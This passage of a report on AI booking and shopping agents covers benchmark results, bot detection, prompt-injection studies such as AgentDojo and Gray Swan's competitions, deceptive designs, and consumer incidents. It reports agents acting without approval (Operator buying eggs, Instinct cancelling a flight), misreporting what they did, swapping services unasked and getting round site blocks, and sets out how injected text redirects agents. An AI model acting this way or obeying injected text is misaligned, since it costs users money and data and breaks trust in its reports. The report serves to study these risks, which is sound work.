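| The site blocked the agent as an automated visitor | 8 |
| The run ended before the final submission | 7 |
| The agent got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It repeated actions in a loop | 3 |
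| It made up details | 2 |

An agent blocked on one website may switch to another. In one run on the property site Zillow, an agent using the Chinese model GLM-5 had to find a one-bedroom flat in Toronto and apply for it. The site required the agent to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. The agent correctly identified the obstacle, tried several ways around it and then moved to a different rental site, where it searched for flats but applied for none. Other agents replaced Uber Eats with DoorDash without telling the customer. A booking agent that did the same might buy from a reseller when the traveller had asked for the airline's own site, and the traveller would find out only when trying to change the ticket.

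The researchers describe the runs that end before submission as hesitation at the last step, but their main example does not quite fit. On a cosmetics site, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put the right two products in the basket and reached the checkout. The record stops while it is typing the street address, less than three minutes into a run that could have lasted 30. A model reluctant to buy would more likely stop at the purchase button than in the middle of a word. A technical fault could have ended this run, although six of the eight models did fail many times at the final confirmation.

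In another run, the same model ordered a meal on DoorDash and said that both items in the basket were correct. It reached the checkout page, but the browser's request had no basket number, so the restaurant would have received nothing. A similar failure when booking a flight would leave the traveller without a ticket while the agent reported no problem.

Failed runs were usually longer than successful ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made a median of 120 tool calls when it failed and 64 when it succeeded. In one failed run, Gemini 3 Flash tried to create a meeting poll and kept sending an invalid command for the same button, adding the word "Inner" to the button's label about 108 times. A scaffold could catch such loops by stopping the agent after several identical errors.

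### A flight form without the obstacles

Agents had much less trouble on a page without these obstacles. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested seven agents on a website built for the study, with a flight-booking form, a shop and a forum. The flight form had text boxes, date pickers, drop-down menus and switches. The agents were ChatGPT agent, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's browser Atlas, Anthropic's browser extension Claude for Chrome, Meta's Manus, and the open-source programs Browser Use and Skyvern. All seven completed all three tasks, typically within three minutes, though Skyvern took up to ten on the flight form.

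Ordinary form controls are therefore unlikely to explain most of the agents' failures on ClawBench, even though agents made more mistakes with some controls in closed tests.

However, this result is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. Wang and colleagues wanted to record how agents behave, not how often they err, so they don't give an error rate or report whether the agents entered the right details. They also left out Google's Project Mariner because it could not complete the tasks, so the perfect record partly reflects how they chose the agents.

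### How a site recognises an agent

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of clue for telling agents from people. The first is browser details such as screen size, fonts and time zone, which are much the same for a traveller and an agent running in the traveller's own browser. The second is behaviour. People type unevenly, move the pointer along a path and scroll in long, irregular movements. The agents pasted text or typed at machine speed, jumped the pointer straight to each button and scrolled in sudden steps. In ClawBench, people left about 200 to 250 milliseconds between keystrokes, while agents left at most 16 milliseconds.

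A program trained on both kinds of clue could almost perfectly distinguish the seven agents from each other and from 56 students. Its accuracy levelled off after about a minute, so a site could recognise an agent well before a three-minute booking was complete. The test favoured the program because it had been trained on the same agents and tasks. When the researchers trained it on the other two tasks and tested it on the flight form, it was much less accurate using behaviour alone, but still worked well using both kinds of clue.

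Sites do not necessarily use such methods. When Wang and colleagues turned on the free blocking tools of Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites, six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The tools fully stopped only Manus, which is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves. Developers might conclude that they should not identify their agents, which would make it harder for sites to admit the agents they are willing to serve. Some companies, such as United, also have policies against agents.

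The free tools may be weaker than those a large travel site pays for. ClawBench's agents also started each run in a new browser with no history or saved logins, which may look more suspicious than a traveller's everyday browser. An agent using the traveller's own browser might meet fewer blocks and login pages than ClawBench's agents did, but no test described here measures the difference.

### What blocked sites do to a score

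Studies differ in how they handle websites that block agents. ClawBench counts a task as failed if the agent cannot get past a CAPTCHA. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) dropped 12 live tasks whose sites blocked automated access or did not load. *RADAR* (2026), a study of government websites, records sites that reject agents separately from sites that are down, because rejecting agents is a property of the site.

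Pham-Dinh and colleagues show how much excluding blocked sites can change an agent's score. They removed sites from Online-Mind2Web if at least half of the attempts there ended with the agent reporting a block. This removed nine sites with 20 tasks in total, none of them travel sites, and the score of the one agent they ran on both versions rose only from 25.7% to 26.1%. On WebVoyager, the same agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%, but most of the 107 tasks they removed were impossible or out of date. Blocks affected 43 tasks, all on the Cambridge Dictionary website, and removing only those could have raised the score by about four points at most.

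Blocking matters more as agents improve. If sites block a share b of the tasks and the agent succeeds at a share s of the rest, its measured success rate is

(1 − b) × s

Suppose websites block an agent from 20 of 300 tasks, as in Online-Mind2Web. An agent that succeeds at 26% of the accessible tasks scores 24% overall, and blocks cause about 9% of its failures. An agent that succeeds at 90% of the accessible tasks scores 84% overall, but blocks cause about 42% of its failures, and better planning by the model would not prevent those.

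The same reasoning gives a rough correction for ClawBench. Blocks appeared in 8 of the 26 failures the researchers read. If that share held for all 102 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures, excluding the roughly 31 blocked tasks would raise its success rate from 33% to about 42%. The 26 runs were not a random sample, but it seems the model would still have failed more than half of the tasks it could reach.

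Someone comparing models should leave out blocks, since they depend on the site and the network, but a traveller should count them. A blocked agent does not deliver a ticket, though it does not spend any money either.

### What a model judge can miss

Most live tests use a model to judge whether an agent succeeded, because people would take too long to read thousands of runs. Logeswaran and colleagues found that their judge overcounted successes when they also gave it the agent's list of actions. If the list included typing "New York" into a box, the judge often treated the text as entered, whether or not the page had accepted it. For Claude Computer Use, adding the list raised the measured success rate from 16.8% to 21.8% and made the judge's verdicts agree less well with people's.

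ClawBench's judge had more evidence and judged Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs well. It passed 51 runs, a human reviewer passed 53, and the published agreement rate implies that both passed 47 of the same runs. For GPT-5.4, the judge and reviewer agreed on 85% of runs but passed none of the same ones. The judge passed 10, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed on 23, the sum of the two. When successes are rare, an agreement rate mostly reflects the obvious failures, so a judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have agreed with the reviewer more often, 92% of the time.

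Some individual verdicts are doubtful for other reasons. The DoorDash task asked for one 20-piece box of chicken nuggets, and the judge criticised the agent for choosing exactly that, apparently because the person in the reference run had bought two boxes of ten. The agent's run would have failed anyway. In a task on the charity site Make-A-Wish, the judge passed an agent that had invented a phone number. It also passed a run on the American insurance site Insurify in which the agent collected quotes for the wrong place. The customer lived in Toronto, but the site rejected the Canadian postcode, so the agent entered one from New York.

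Judges can be more reliable when they see the website's server log. Pham-Dinh and colleagues gave their judge the log of requests on websites they had built, and it agreed with a human on about 92% of runs, close to the 93% agreement between two people. Researchers have no such log for a real airline's site. A judge that sees only the chosen flight also can't tell whether a cheaper nonstop was available at that moment, and the traveller in the Chicago example mainly wanted the cheapest nonstop.

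### Newer models

Few results on live websites are available for the strongest models of late 2026. According to Princeton's page for *Online Mind2Web*, the group has paused adding new models to its leaderboard while it works on measuring reliability.

On copies of websites, newer agents do well even on tasks that require changing something on the site. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (November 2026) describes an agent that completed 274 of 374 such tasks (73.3%) on a checked version of WebArena. That is more than twice the best ClawBench score, but the models and tasks differ, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to obstacles on live sites.

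*Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (2026) suggests that agents can usually click and type well enough, and that their main weakness is not knowing where to go on an unfamiliar site or how to tell when a job is complete. It proposes turning recordings of people using websites into short written guides that list the steps, the signs of success and ways to recover from common errors. Such a guide might help an agent recognise an unfinished checkout, but would not help it get past a block.

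ClawBench also has a newer set of 130 tasks on 63 platforms, scored in two stages. Software first checks whether the agent sent a final request of the right form, and a model then judges whether the contents matched the instruction. The leaderboard on TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* page has one entry for this set, a model listed as Owl Alpha. It sent a final request in 63 of the 130 tasks, but the contents were right in only 24. By the judge's count, the other 39 submissions, 30% of all attempts, would have sent a real company the wrong order or form. The success rate alone, 18%, would count these the same as the 67 attempts in which the agent submitted nothing.

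## Experiments with hostile or misleading content

Researchers have tested agents on content written to make them act for someone other than the user, to measure how often an outsider could misuse an agent that holds a login or a payment card. Pop-ups, CAPTCHAs and unfamiliar forms also make a booking harder, but they are not designed for that purpose. Other studies cover page designs and sales tactics that influence what an agent buys without taking control of it. Some of these designs and tactics are legal, and travellers already encounter them on ordinary booking sites.

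### How text on a page can redirect an agent

A language model receives the traveller's request, the scaffold's instructions and the contents of a web page as one long input. The scaffold can label each part, and companies train models to tell the user's instructions from other text, but neither measure guarantees that a model will tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in a page or message that the agent mistakes for an instruction from its user.

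A conventional booking program is much less exposed to this attack, because it displays a hotel's description without acting on it. OpenAI explains that the attack targets the agent inside the browser rather than the user or a flaw in the browser's software, so a careful traveller with an up-to-date browser is still at risk. Anthropic points out that an attacker who influences a browser agent can exploit the many actions it can take, such as filling in forms or downloading files.

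In the Chicago case, the traveller could lose money if the agent bought something else with the saved card. The agent could also leak personal data, since it has the traveller's name, date of birth and contact details, and perhaps access to their email. Or the traveller could get the wrong itinerary. If hidden text led the agent to favour one seller, it might still book a nonstop Friday flight for under $300, but not the cheapest one. The traveller would probably never notice, because the ticket would look ordinary.

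As Nolan (2025) reported in *Fortune*, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that some attacks on AI browsers are probably here to stay.

### AgentDojo: travel and banking under attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in four simulated settings: an office, a workplace chat system, a bank and a travel agency. The settings contain 97 ordinary tasks, including 20 in travel and 16 in banking. Each setting also has a list of attacker goals. In one travel example, the user wants the cheapest top-rated hotel in London, while the attacker wants the agent to reserve the most expensive hotel in Paris. In a banking example, the user wants to pay a bill, while the attacker wants to take as much of the user's money as possible.

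The researchers paired every task with every attacker's goal in the same setting, which gave 629 cases, including 140 in travel and 144 in banking. They put the hostile text in data that the agent would need to read for its task, so the results measure how often an attack works once an agent encounters it, not how often agents encounter attacks.

Short programs check the final state of the simulated accounts and the agent's answer. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a model as judge, because text that fools the agent might fool the judge as well. They report three scores:

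- Usefulness without attack is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody interferes.
- Usefulness under attack is the share of cases in which it still completes the user's task, with no harmful side effects.
- Attack success is the share of cases in which the agent does everything the attacker wanted.

| Model | Useful without attack | Useful under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
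| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 78.2% | 51.2% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.0% | 50.1% | 47.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 63.4% | 54.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45.6% | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 33.9% | 34.7% | 8.4% |
| Command R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 300 of the 629 cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker models often fail at the attacker's task as well as the user's. Command R+ was still a poor choice for banking because it could complete only a quarter of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus was an exception to the trend. It was almost as useful as GPT-4o but carried out the attacker's goal about a quarter as often.

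Under attack, GPT-4o's success rates on the user's task and the attacker's task add up to almost 98%. If no run counted towards both, the model would have failed at both tasks in only about 2% of runs, which is hard to believe when it fails 31% of user tasks without an attack. The count of useful runs probably includes some in which the agent completed both tasks, although the stated definition excludes them. In such a run, a traveller would receive the right ticket and have no reason to suspect that the agent had also done what the attacker wanted.

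In the workplace chat system, where attackers controlled much of the text the agent read, 92% of attacks on GPT-4o succeeded. The overall rate implies that about 39% succeeded in the other three settings combined. An agent may likewise be safer on an airline's own pages than on a site full of reviews and listings written by strangers, although AgentDojo does not test this.

One attack in the travel setting tried to make the agent book the expensive Paris hotel and also email out the user's personal information. It never succeeded, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two. The score counts these cases as failed attacks, even though the user could still have paid for a hotel room or lost private data.

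The researchers tried several defences with GPT-4o. The most effective one made the model choose the tools it needed before it read any outside text, and blocked the rest. This cut attack success to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only required looking something up, while the attacker needed a write action. This defence offers less protection to someone buying a ticket, because the agent needs the payment tool for the real purchase. In 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

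### Rates that laboratories have published since

Success rates for attacks have fallen sharply since 2024, at least for some models and in the companies' own tests. Anthropic has published especially detailed figures. For its browser extension, it used an automated attacker that tries and combines known methods and gets 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic reported these rates when it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025:

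| Model in the browser extension | Model alone | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |

The safeguards around the model helped more than a better model did. Replacing Sonnet 4.5 with Opus 4.5 lowered the rate by about two fifths, while adding the safeguards to either model lowered it by more than four fifths.

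These are rates per attack, and an attacker may get more than one try. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attack attempt independently has a 1.4% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 13% over ten attempts and 76% over 100. The true figure for 100 attempts could be much lower if nearly all the successes came from a few vulnerable environments. Anthropic's average does not show how the successes were spread across environments.

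Later figures suggest that vulnerability varies between scenarios. VentureBeat took them from the February 2026 system card, or safety report, for Claude Opus 4.6. When the agent operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt at least one attack had succeeded in 78.6% of the scenarios. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, eight would have been enough to reach that level, so attacks must have succeeded quickly in some scenarios and not at all in others. With safeguards, the figure after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The two 200-attempt percentages are consistent with a set of just 14 scenarios (11 and 8 of them), so they are rough estimates.

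In a coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts. Booking through a browser is more like operating a computer through its screen than writing code, so a company's best figure may not be relevant to a traveller. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that few attacks succeeded when typed directly into the chat, but more did when they came through tools and outside content, as they would for a booking agent.

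Public competitions let people outside the laboratories test models. Dziemian (2026) describes one run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the results.

Gray Swan has since built a benchmark from attacks submitted to its competitions. It covers 37 scenarios, with harms that include stolen data and unintended payments, and uses 1,804 attacks that worked on several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts:

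| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. A traveller's exposure to attacks could therefore be many times higher with one model than with another. But Fable 5.1's figures rest on only five successful attacks in 7,124 runs. Most of these came when it operated a computer through the screen, where the rate after 15 attempts was 4.1%. About a quarter of the runs went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because they triggered Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests. The attack success rate did not clearly differ between the two models.

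The choice of attacks also affects the results. The Decoder reported that Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in an earlier version of the benchmark. Its rate was 4.8% in the September results, which included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. The company warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

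For browser agents, The Decoder reports an even better result from Opus 5's system card, with no successful attacks across 129 scenarios. Even if attacks had a 1% chance of succeeding in each scenario, there would be about a one in four chance that none succeeded. In the September card, Anthropic explains that its browser test uses attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7, so an attacker who adapted to a newer model might do better. The old attacks also still work on newer models without the additional safeguards, so a product that uses the same model without them may be less safe.

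### What a success rate means for one booking

A traveller's risk depends on two probabilities:

chance of a successful attack = chance of meeting an attack × chance that it works

The experiments measure how often attacks succeed, but not how often agents encounter them. Attacks on Opus 4.5 with safeguards succeeded 1.4% of the time. At that rate, if one booking in 1,000 met a single attack, an attack would succeed in about one booking in 70,000. If one booking in 100,000 did, an attack would succeed in about one in seven million. The tests don't show which assumption is closer to the truth, or how much effort criminals are putting into such attacks.

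Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests for coding and computer use favour the attacker, who can practise on the exact scenario and try many times. A real attacker usually doesn't know how the target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are reasonable, but an attacker can also try many travellers once each, as in the system card's example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. A single attempt succeeds against Fable 5.1 roughly 0.1% of the time. At that rate, a hostile listing read by 100,000 agents would succeed against about 100 of them.

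A low attack success rate therefore protects an individual traveller better than it protects the public. The rate also doesn't measure how much each victim would lose, which depends on the agent's permissions and on whether a spending limit or confirmation step stops the purchase.

### Deceptive page designs

Some pages mislead buyers without hidden instructions, using design tricks called dark patterns. A checkout page might have travel insurance already selected or make the button for declining it hard to find. An agent that follows the page's cues might buy the insurance as if the task required it. Some of these designs are legal and others are not, depending on the country.

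*DECEPTICON* (2025) tests deceptive designs on purpose-built pages and real websites. Each purpose-built task has a control version without the deceptive element, so the researchers can tell whether an agent failed because of the deception or because the page was difficult anyway. The real websites have no controls because the researchers can't remove the designs from them. Among the agents tested, one combines Claude Sonnet 4 with a program called Magnitude, and another combines OpenAI's o3 with Browser Use.

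The study scores task success separately from manipulation. An agent succeeds at the task if it reaches the result the user asked for, even if it also adds other items. The manipulation score records whether the deceptive design worked, regardless of whether the agent completed the task.

Suppose the agent books the $265 Chicago flight with free seat choice but leaves $25 of insurance selected. The traveller gets the right flight and an aisle seat. A test that checked only the flight would count this as a success, and a spending cap set at the traveller's $300 limit would allow the $290 total. The traveller would have to compare the items in the order with the original request to catch the extra charge.

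People fall for dark patterns too, so a high failure rate for agents would not by itself show that delegating a booking is riskier than making it yourself. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) cites research in which repeated consent requests and deceptive pages left people overwhelmed and resigned. It also mentions an experiment that compared agents, people and agents under human supervision on the same kinds of page. That comparison is the most useful for a traveller deciding whether to book alone, hand the task over or watch the agent do it.

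### Persuasive sellers in a simulated market

Agents may also deal with sellers that use agents of their own. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a simulated market built at Microsoft, where assistant agents buy for customers and service agents sell for invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version has 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay.

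Each customer wants one to three items and one or two further features, such as outdoor seating or live music. The customer's benefit from a purchase is

value × fit − price

The value is twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. If the items cost $10 on average, a suitable meal for $9 gives a benefit of $11 ($20 − $9), while a $9 meal at a restaurant without the requested live music gives a loss of $9.

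Assistants running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total benefit when they received the three best matches for each request. With an ordinary search, the leading commercial models did less well, but they still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu. Asking businesses about features missing from the search results evidently helped.

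Total benefit fell when the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might have done better at its normal settings. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. A longer list of flights may therefore not help a traveller unless the scaffold filters it first.

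The researchers then let one business manipulate its description, using tactics that included fake awards, fake customer reviews, alarming claims about competitors and prompt injection. False claims of this kind would be illegal advertising in many countries, so the results apply more to dishonest sellers than to lawful persuasion.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also fairly resistant, although in one restaurant test with a strong prompt injection, Gemini made an average of 1.6 of three possible payments to the manipulative business. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Under prompt injection, they often sent all their payments to the manipulative business, and ordinary false claims also increased that business's sales. The later commercial models resisted manipulation better than GPT-4o,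 which matches the improvement in laboratory tests, but the study includes no models from 2026.

A seller can also gain an advantage without saying anything false. Travel sites often sell prominent positions in their search results, and Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of position by showing assistants three identical businesses in different orders. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often, while Qwen3-4B chose the last business in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches. Paying for the top position would have gained a seller little with the three stronger models. The test changed only the order, but a real sponsored listing may also have a label, a larger picture or a special offer.

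The order in which offers arrived mattered far more. Every model preferred the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time, and the models rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest gap they describe was in the contractor market, where GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3%, a ratio of 4.5. Those percentages are consistent with 9 and 2 purchases out of 15, so the exact ratios are uncertain.

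If the offers were as similar as the businesses in the ranking test, a customer lost nothing when the assistant took the first one. The habit hurts the customer when a later offer is better, and the researchers suggest that it may partly explain why longer search results led to worse purchases.

An airline's search tool typically returns many flights at once, so this bias may matter little there. It would matter more if the agent asked several sellers for a price and one replied first. The first nonstop flight under $300 would satisfy the traveller's limit but might not be the cheapest. The scaffold could reduce this risk by waiting a fixed time for replies and having ordinary software sort them by total price before the model chooses.

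## Incidents and field tests of consumer products

In the best-documented case of a consumer agent making a purchase without approval, OpenAI's first browser agent, Operator, bought a dozen eggs in February 2025 for a journalist who had asked it only to find some. No attacker was involved. The same could happen to a traveller who asks an agent to search for flights and gives it a login so that it can search.

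### How Operator bought the eggs

In *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler describes telling Operator to look for the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery to an address he gave it. Operator needed his logins to search the grocery delivery services. It found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler told it that it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, a credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

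The eggs cost $13.19. Delivery added $7.99, service fees $4, a priority fee $3, a tip $3 and a bag 25 cents, for a total of $31.43. Operator had also failed at the search, since four dozen eggs from Mercato would have met the minimum order at $23.96, before any delivery charge.

Operator reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68. Fowler thinks Instacart's checkout screen probably obscured some of the fees. That can't be the whole explanation, because no combination of the charges in the article adds up to $19.68. Operator may have reported an earlier estimate or just got the number wrong.

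Fowler had meant to give Operator look-only permission, the lowest of the four levels, but the logins also let it buy things. To keep passwords private, Operator asked users to take over the browser and type them in, and it stopped recording while they did. But anyone logged in to the account, including Operator, could still use the cards saved there. Fowler reports not having thought about that at the time.

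That left the confirmation step as the only barrier. Under OpenAI's rules, Operator was supposed to ask the user before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other cases. The company promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

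In its statement, OpenAI doesn't identify what was ambiguous about this request. Fowler's remark about adding eggs to check the price may have contributed, because it allowed Operator to fill a basket, which is one click from placing an order. But the remark was about a different shop and did not authorise a purchase.

### Complaints about Instinct

A newer product, Instinct, has drawn similar complaints. Its founder, Noah Shinn, helped create τ-bench, the simulated airline desk where the agent must get an explicit yes before every booking or change. Huxiu's *个人Agent公司Instinct完成10亿美元C轮融资，估值100亿美元* (2026) reports that Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Users text it, call it or forward emails to it, and it can operate websites, read verification codes and pay with the user's card. It was still invitation-only at the end of September 2026.

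*A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports a complaint about Instinct and links to the user's post on X. The user asked Instinct to look up the cancellation terms for a flight, and Instinct cancelled the flight, reportedly while trying to display the terms and before showing what cancelling would cost.

This could plausibly happen because some sites show the refund only after a customer has begun to cancel, so an agent looking up the terms may have to start the cancellation process. The agent is then one click away from cancelling, even if the user only asked about the refund.

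Another user, in Los Angeles, posted about a $200 charge for a restaurant reservation that Instinct had made without authorisation. The headline in Direct Message News calls it a no-show fee, but the article calls it a cancellation fee. This report and the one about the flight cancellation each rest on one customer's word. A third user temporarily lost access to an account at Resy, a restaurant booking service, after Instinct repeatedly tried to get a reservation. The article cites a Business Insider report for that case.

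In a milder incident in August 2026, the AI personal assistant Instinct sent an innocuous email from the account of Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, without asking her first, according to AI Incident Database's *Instinct AI Personal Assistant Reportedly Sent Email From Moxxie Ventures Founder's Account* (2026). Stanton then disconnected Instinct from the account.

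Disconnecting an agent does not necessarily delete the data it has already collected. AI Incident Database's *Instinct AI Personal Assistant Reportedly Summarized an AI Product Founder's Retained Emails* (2026) reports that Claire Vo, the founder of an AI product company, received a summary of her emails three hours after she revoked Instinct's access to her Google account. Instinct could no longer access the live inbox but had kept copies of emails for later searches. For a traveller, such copies could include old itineraries and booking references.

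Some testers worried about Instinct's access even when it used that access successfully. Captain Compliance's *Instinct’s AI Assistant Can Book the Table — and Keep the Inbox* collects several of their posts. One tester watched it take a sign-up code from an email and book a table through Resy. Websites send such codes to check that the account's owner is present, but an agent that reads the inbox can pass the check alone. Another tester deleted their account after seeing how easily a prompt injection in an email could steer the agent.

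Spear Street Technology, the company behind Instinct, did not answer TechCrunch's questions before the news site published its report on the complaints. The company later told the Wall Street Journal that it was taking the security concerns seriously. According to the AI Incident Database, the company also made changes to prevent some actions, and a product designer quoted by Captain Compliance noted a new setting for deleting retained data. These responses address the complaints about email and privacy but don't explain the cancelled flight or the restaurant charge.

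According to an interview published by Huxiu, Shinn's company runs two separate checks, one on incoming information and one on outgoing actions. They are meant to block hostile instructions and actions based on something the model has made up. Of the two, only a check on outgoing actions could have stopped the flight cancellation, and only if it compared the action with what the user had asked for.

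### Trying the products by hand

Hands-on tests are useful because the tester can describe the whole attempt, even when it succeeds. Fowler used Operator for about a week. It booked a restaurant table and changed a Facebook privacy setting, but it got a date wrong on a calendar and failed to negotiate with a live customer service agent.

Fowler also tested Operator on an internet bill. Operator reported that Comcast had a plan for $13 a month, when Fowler was paying $68. It had missed the minus sign in "-$13", which meant that the plan was $13 cheaper than the current one. Asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator gave the right total and also found in the small print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period. By the listed prices, the plan would have gone from $55 to $71, more than Fowler was already paying.

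Airlines also often quote the price of a new flight as a difference from the old fare, so an agent changing a flight could mistake "+$40" for the whole price and report a fare that is too low. In Fowler's test, a follow-up question was enough to correct the error, but Fowler first had to notice that $13 seemed too low.

Results from September 2026 are more encouraging. Fintech Brainfood, a newsletter about financial technology, reports that its writer asked Instinct to book Sunday lunch at a local pub. Instinct found the pub, completed an awkward web form and made the booking. A few days later the writer left a voice note asking to move the booking back a day, and then had to move it again. Instinct made both changes, although the last request referred to the lunch only as "that thing we did". The newsletter also reports that Instinct filled in medical forms, booked an appointment at a motor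 vehicle office and linked two separate United Airlines reservations for another user, Sheel Mohnot.

Yang's *Why Shopping Agents Are a Security and Payments Headache* describes a test in which the venture capitalist Yuechen Zhao asked Instinct to look up hotels on Booking.com, and the agent also offered to fill in the booking form. Again, a request for information led towards a purchase, but this time the agent raised the idea with the user.

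The Verge tested Meta's personal agent, Muse, in October 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Meta AI agent reserves luxury products for hours* (2026), Muse kept ten luxury items reserved on The RealReal, a resale site, without buying any. Each reservation stopped other shoppers from buying the item for 20 minutes, and Muse could renew it. Holding ten items for an hour takes about 30 reservations, which few people would have the patience to make.

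| Product and date | Task | Attempts described | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, February 2025 | Reserve a restaurant table | 1 | Booked |
| Operator, February 2025 | Find cheap eggs | 1 | Bought without approval |
| Comet, October 2025 | Buy a Southwest ticket | 1 | Bought after approval |
| Instinct, September 2026 | Reserve a pub table and move it | 1 booking, 2 changes | All three worked |
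| Muse, October 2026 | Keep items reserved | 10 items | Held for hours |

Travel Weekly's reporter ran the Comet test, which is the only flight purchase in the table. One success in one attempt is almost no evidence of reliability, and the pub lunch test's three successes in a row are only slightly better evidence.

These testers also chose their own tasks, and people who write about technology probably give clearer instructions and watch the results more closely than most travellers. The newsletter's writer was enthusiastic about Instinct but warned that it "still breaks" and that sometimes "the whole thing fails and hands the job back to you".

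### What the products do at payment

In mid-2026, travellers still usually made the payment themselves. Lasse Vinther, who runs the company Automation Architects, says in Travel News' *AI bookings face flight hurdle* that assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity had become mainstream for planning trips, but that almost all language models sent users to the airline's or travel agency's checkout to book. Vinther expects agents to start buying some simple point-to-point flights on their own within about a year and a half, with spending caps, in markets where people trust them.

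ChatGPT's cloud browser can work on sites where the user has signed it in, and is meant to ask before it books or pays. *AI Booking Bots Are Flooding UK Restaurants* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Muse can complete bookings and purchases with the user's permission. That could mean one general permission or a separate approval for each purchase, which would protect a traveller very differently.

Instinct's newer payment method requires approval every time. Fintech Brainfood describes how it works with Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe, which so far offers it only in the United States:

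1. Instinct finds something to buy.
2. Link sends the user a request that shows the seller and the amount.
3. The user approves the request in Link's own app.
4. Link gives Instinct a single-use card authorised for that amount.

Instinct never sees the user's real card details. Approval also happens outside the agent, so the agent cannot skip it, as Operator did. But the approval request shows only a seller and an amount, so a traveller who approved $265 to an airline could still get a ticket for the wrong Friday.

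Link might not have prevented the incidents described above either. Operator used a card already saved in Fowler's Instacart account, so an agent in the same position would not need a new one from Link. Cancelling a flight usually requires no payment, so it would not trigger a request from Link. A restaurant reservation can also be free to make, even if missing it is expensive. A check on payments therefore misses some write actions that cost people money.

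Norton, a security company with a rival product, takes a broader approach. It says in *Is Instinct safe to use?* that its Family Assistant shows what it plans to do and waits for confirmation before it submits a form, sends a message or books an appointment. This rule would cover a free reservation, if the software always enforces it. OpenAI had a similar rule for Operator.

### Sorting the failures

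These cases fall into five groups, and some belong in more than one. The groups differ in how soon a traveller would notice the failure.

| Kind of failure | Example | When the user is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Acting without approval | Operator's eggs; Instinct's restaurant reservation | At the first card alert or confirmation email |
| Wrong date or traveller | Operator's calendar mistake | On checking the details, or on the day |
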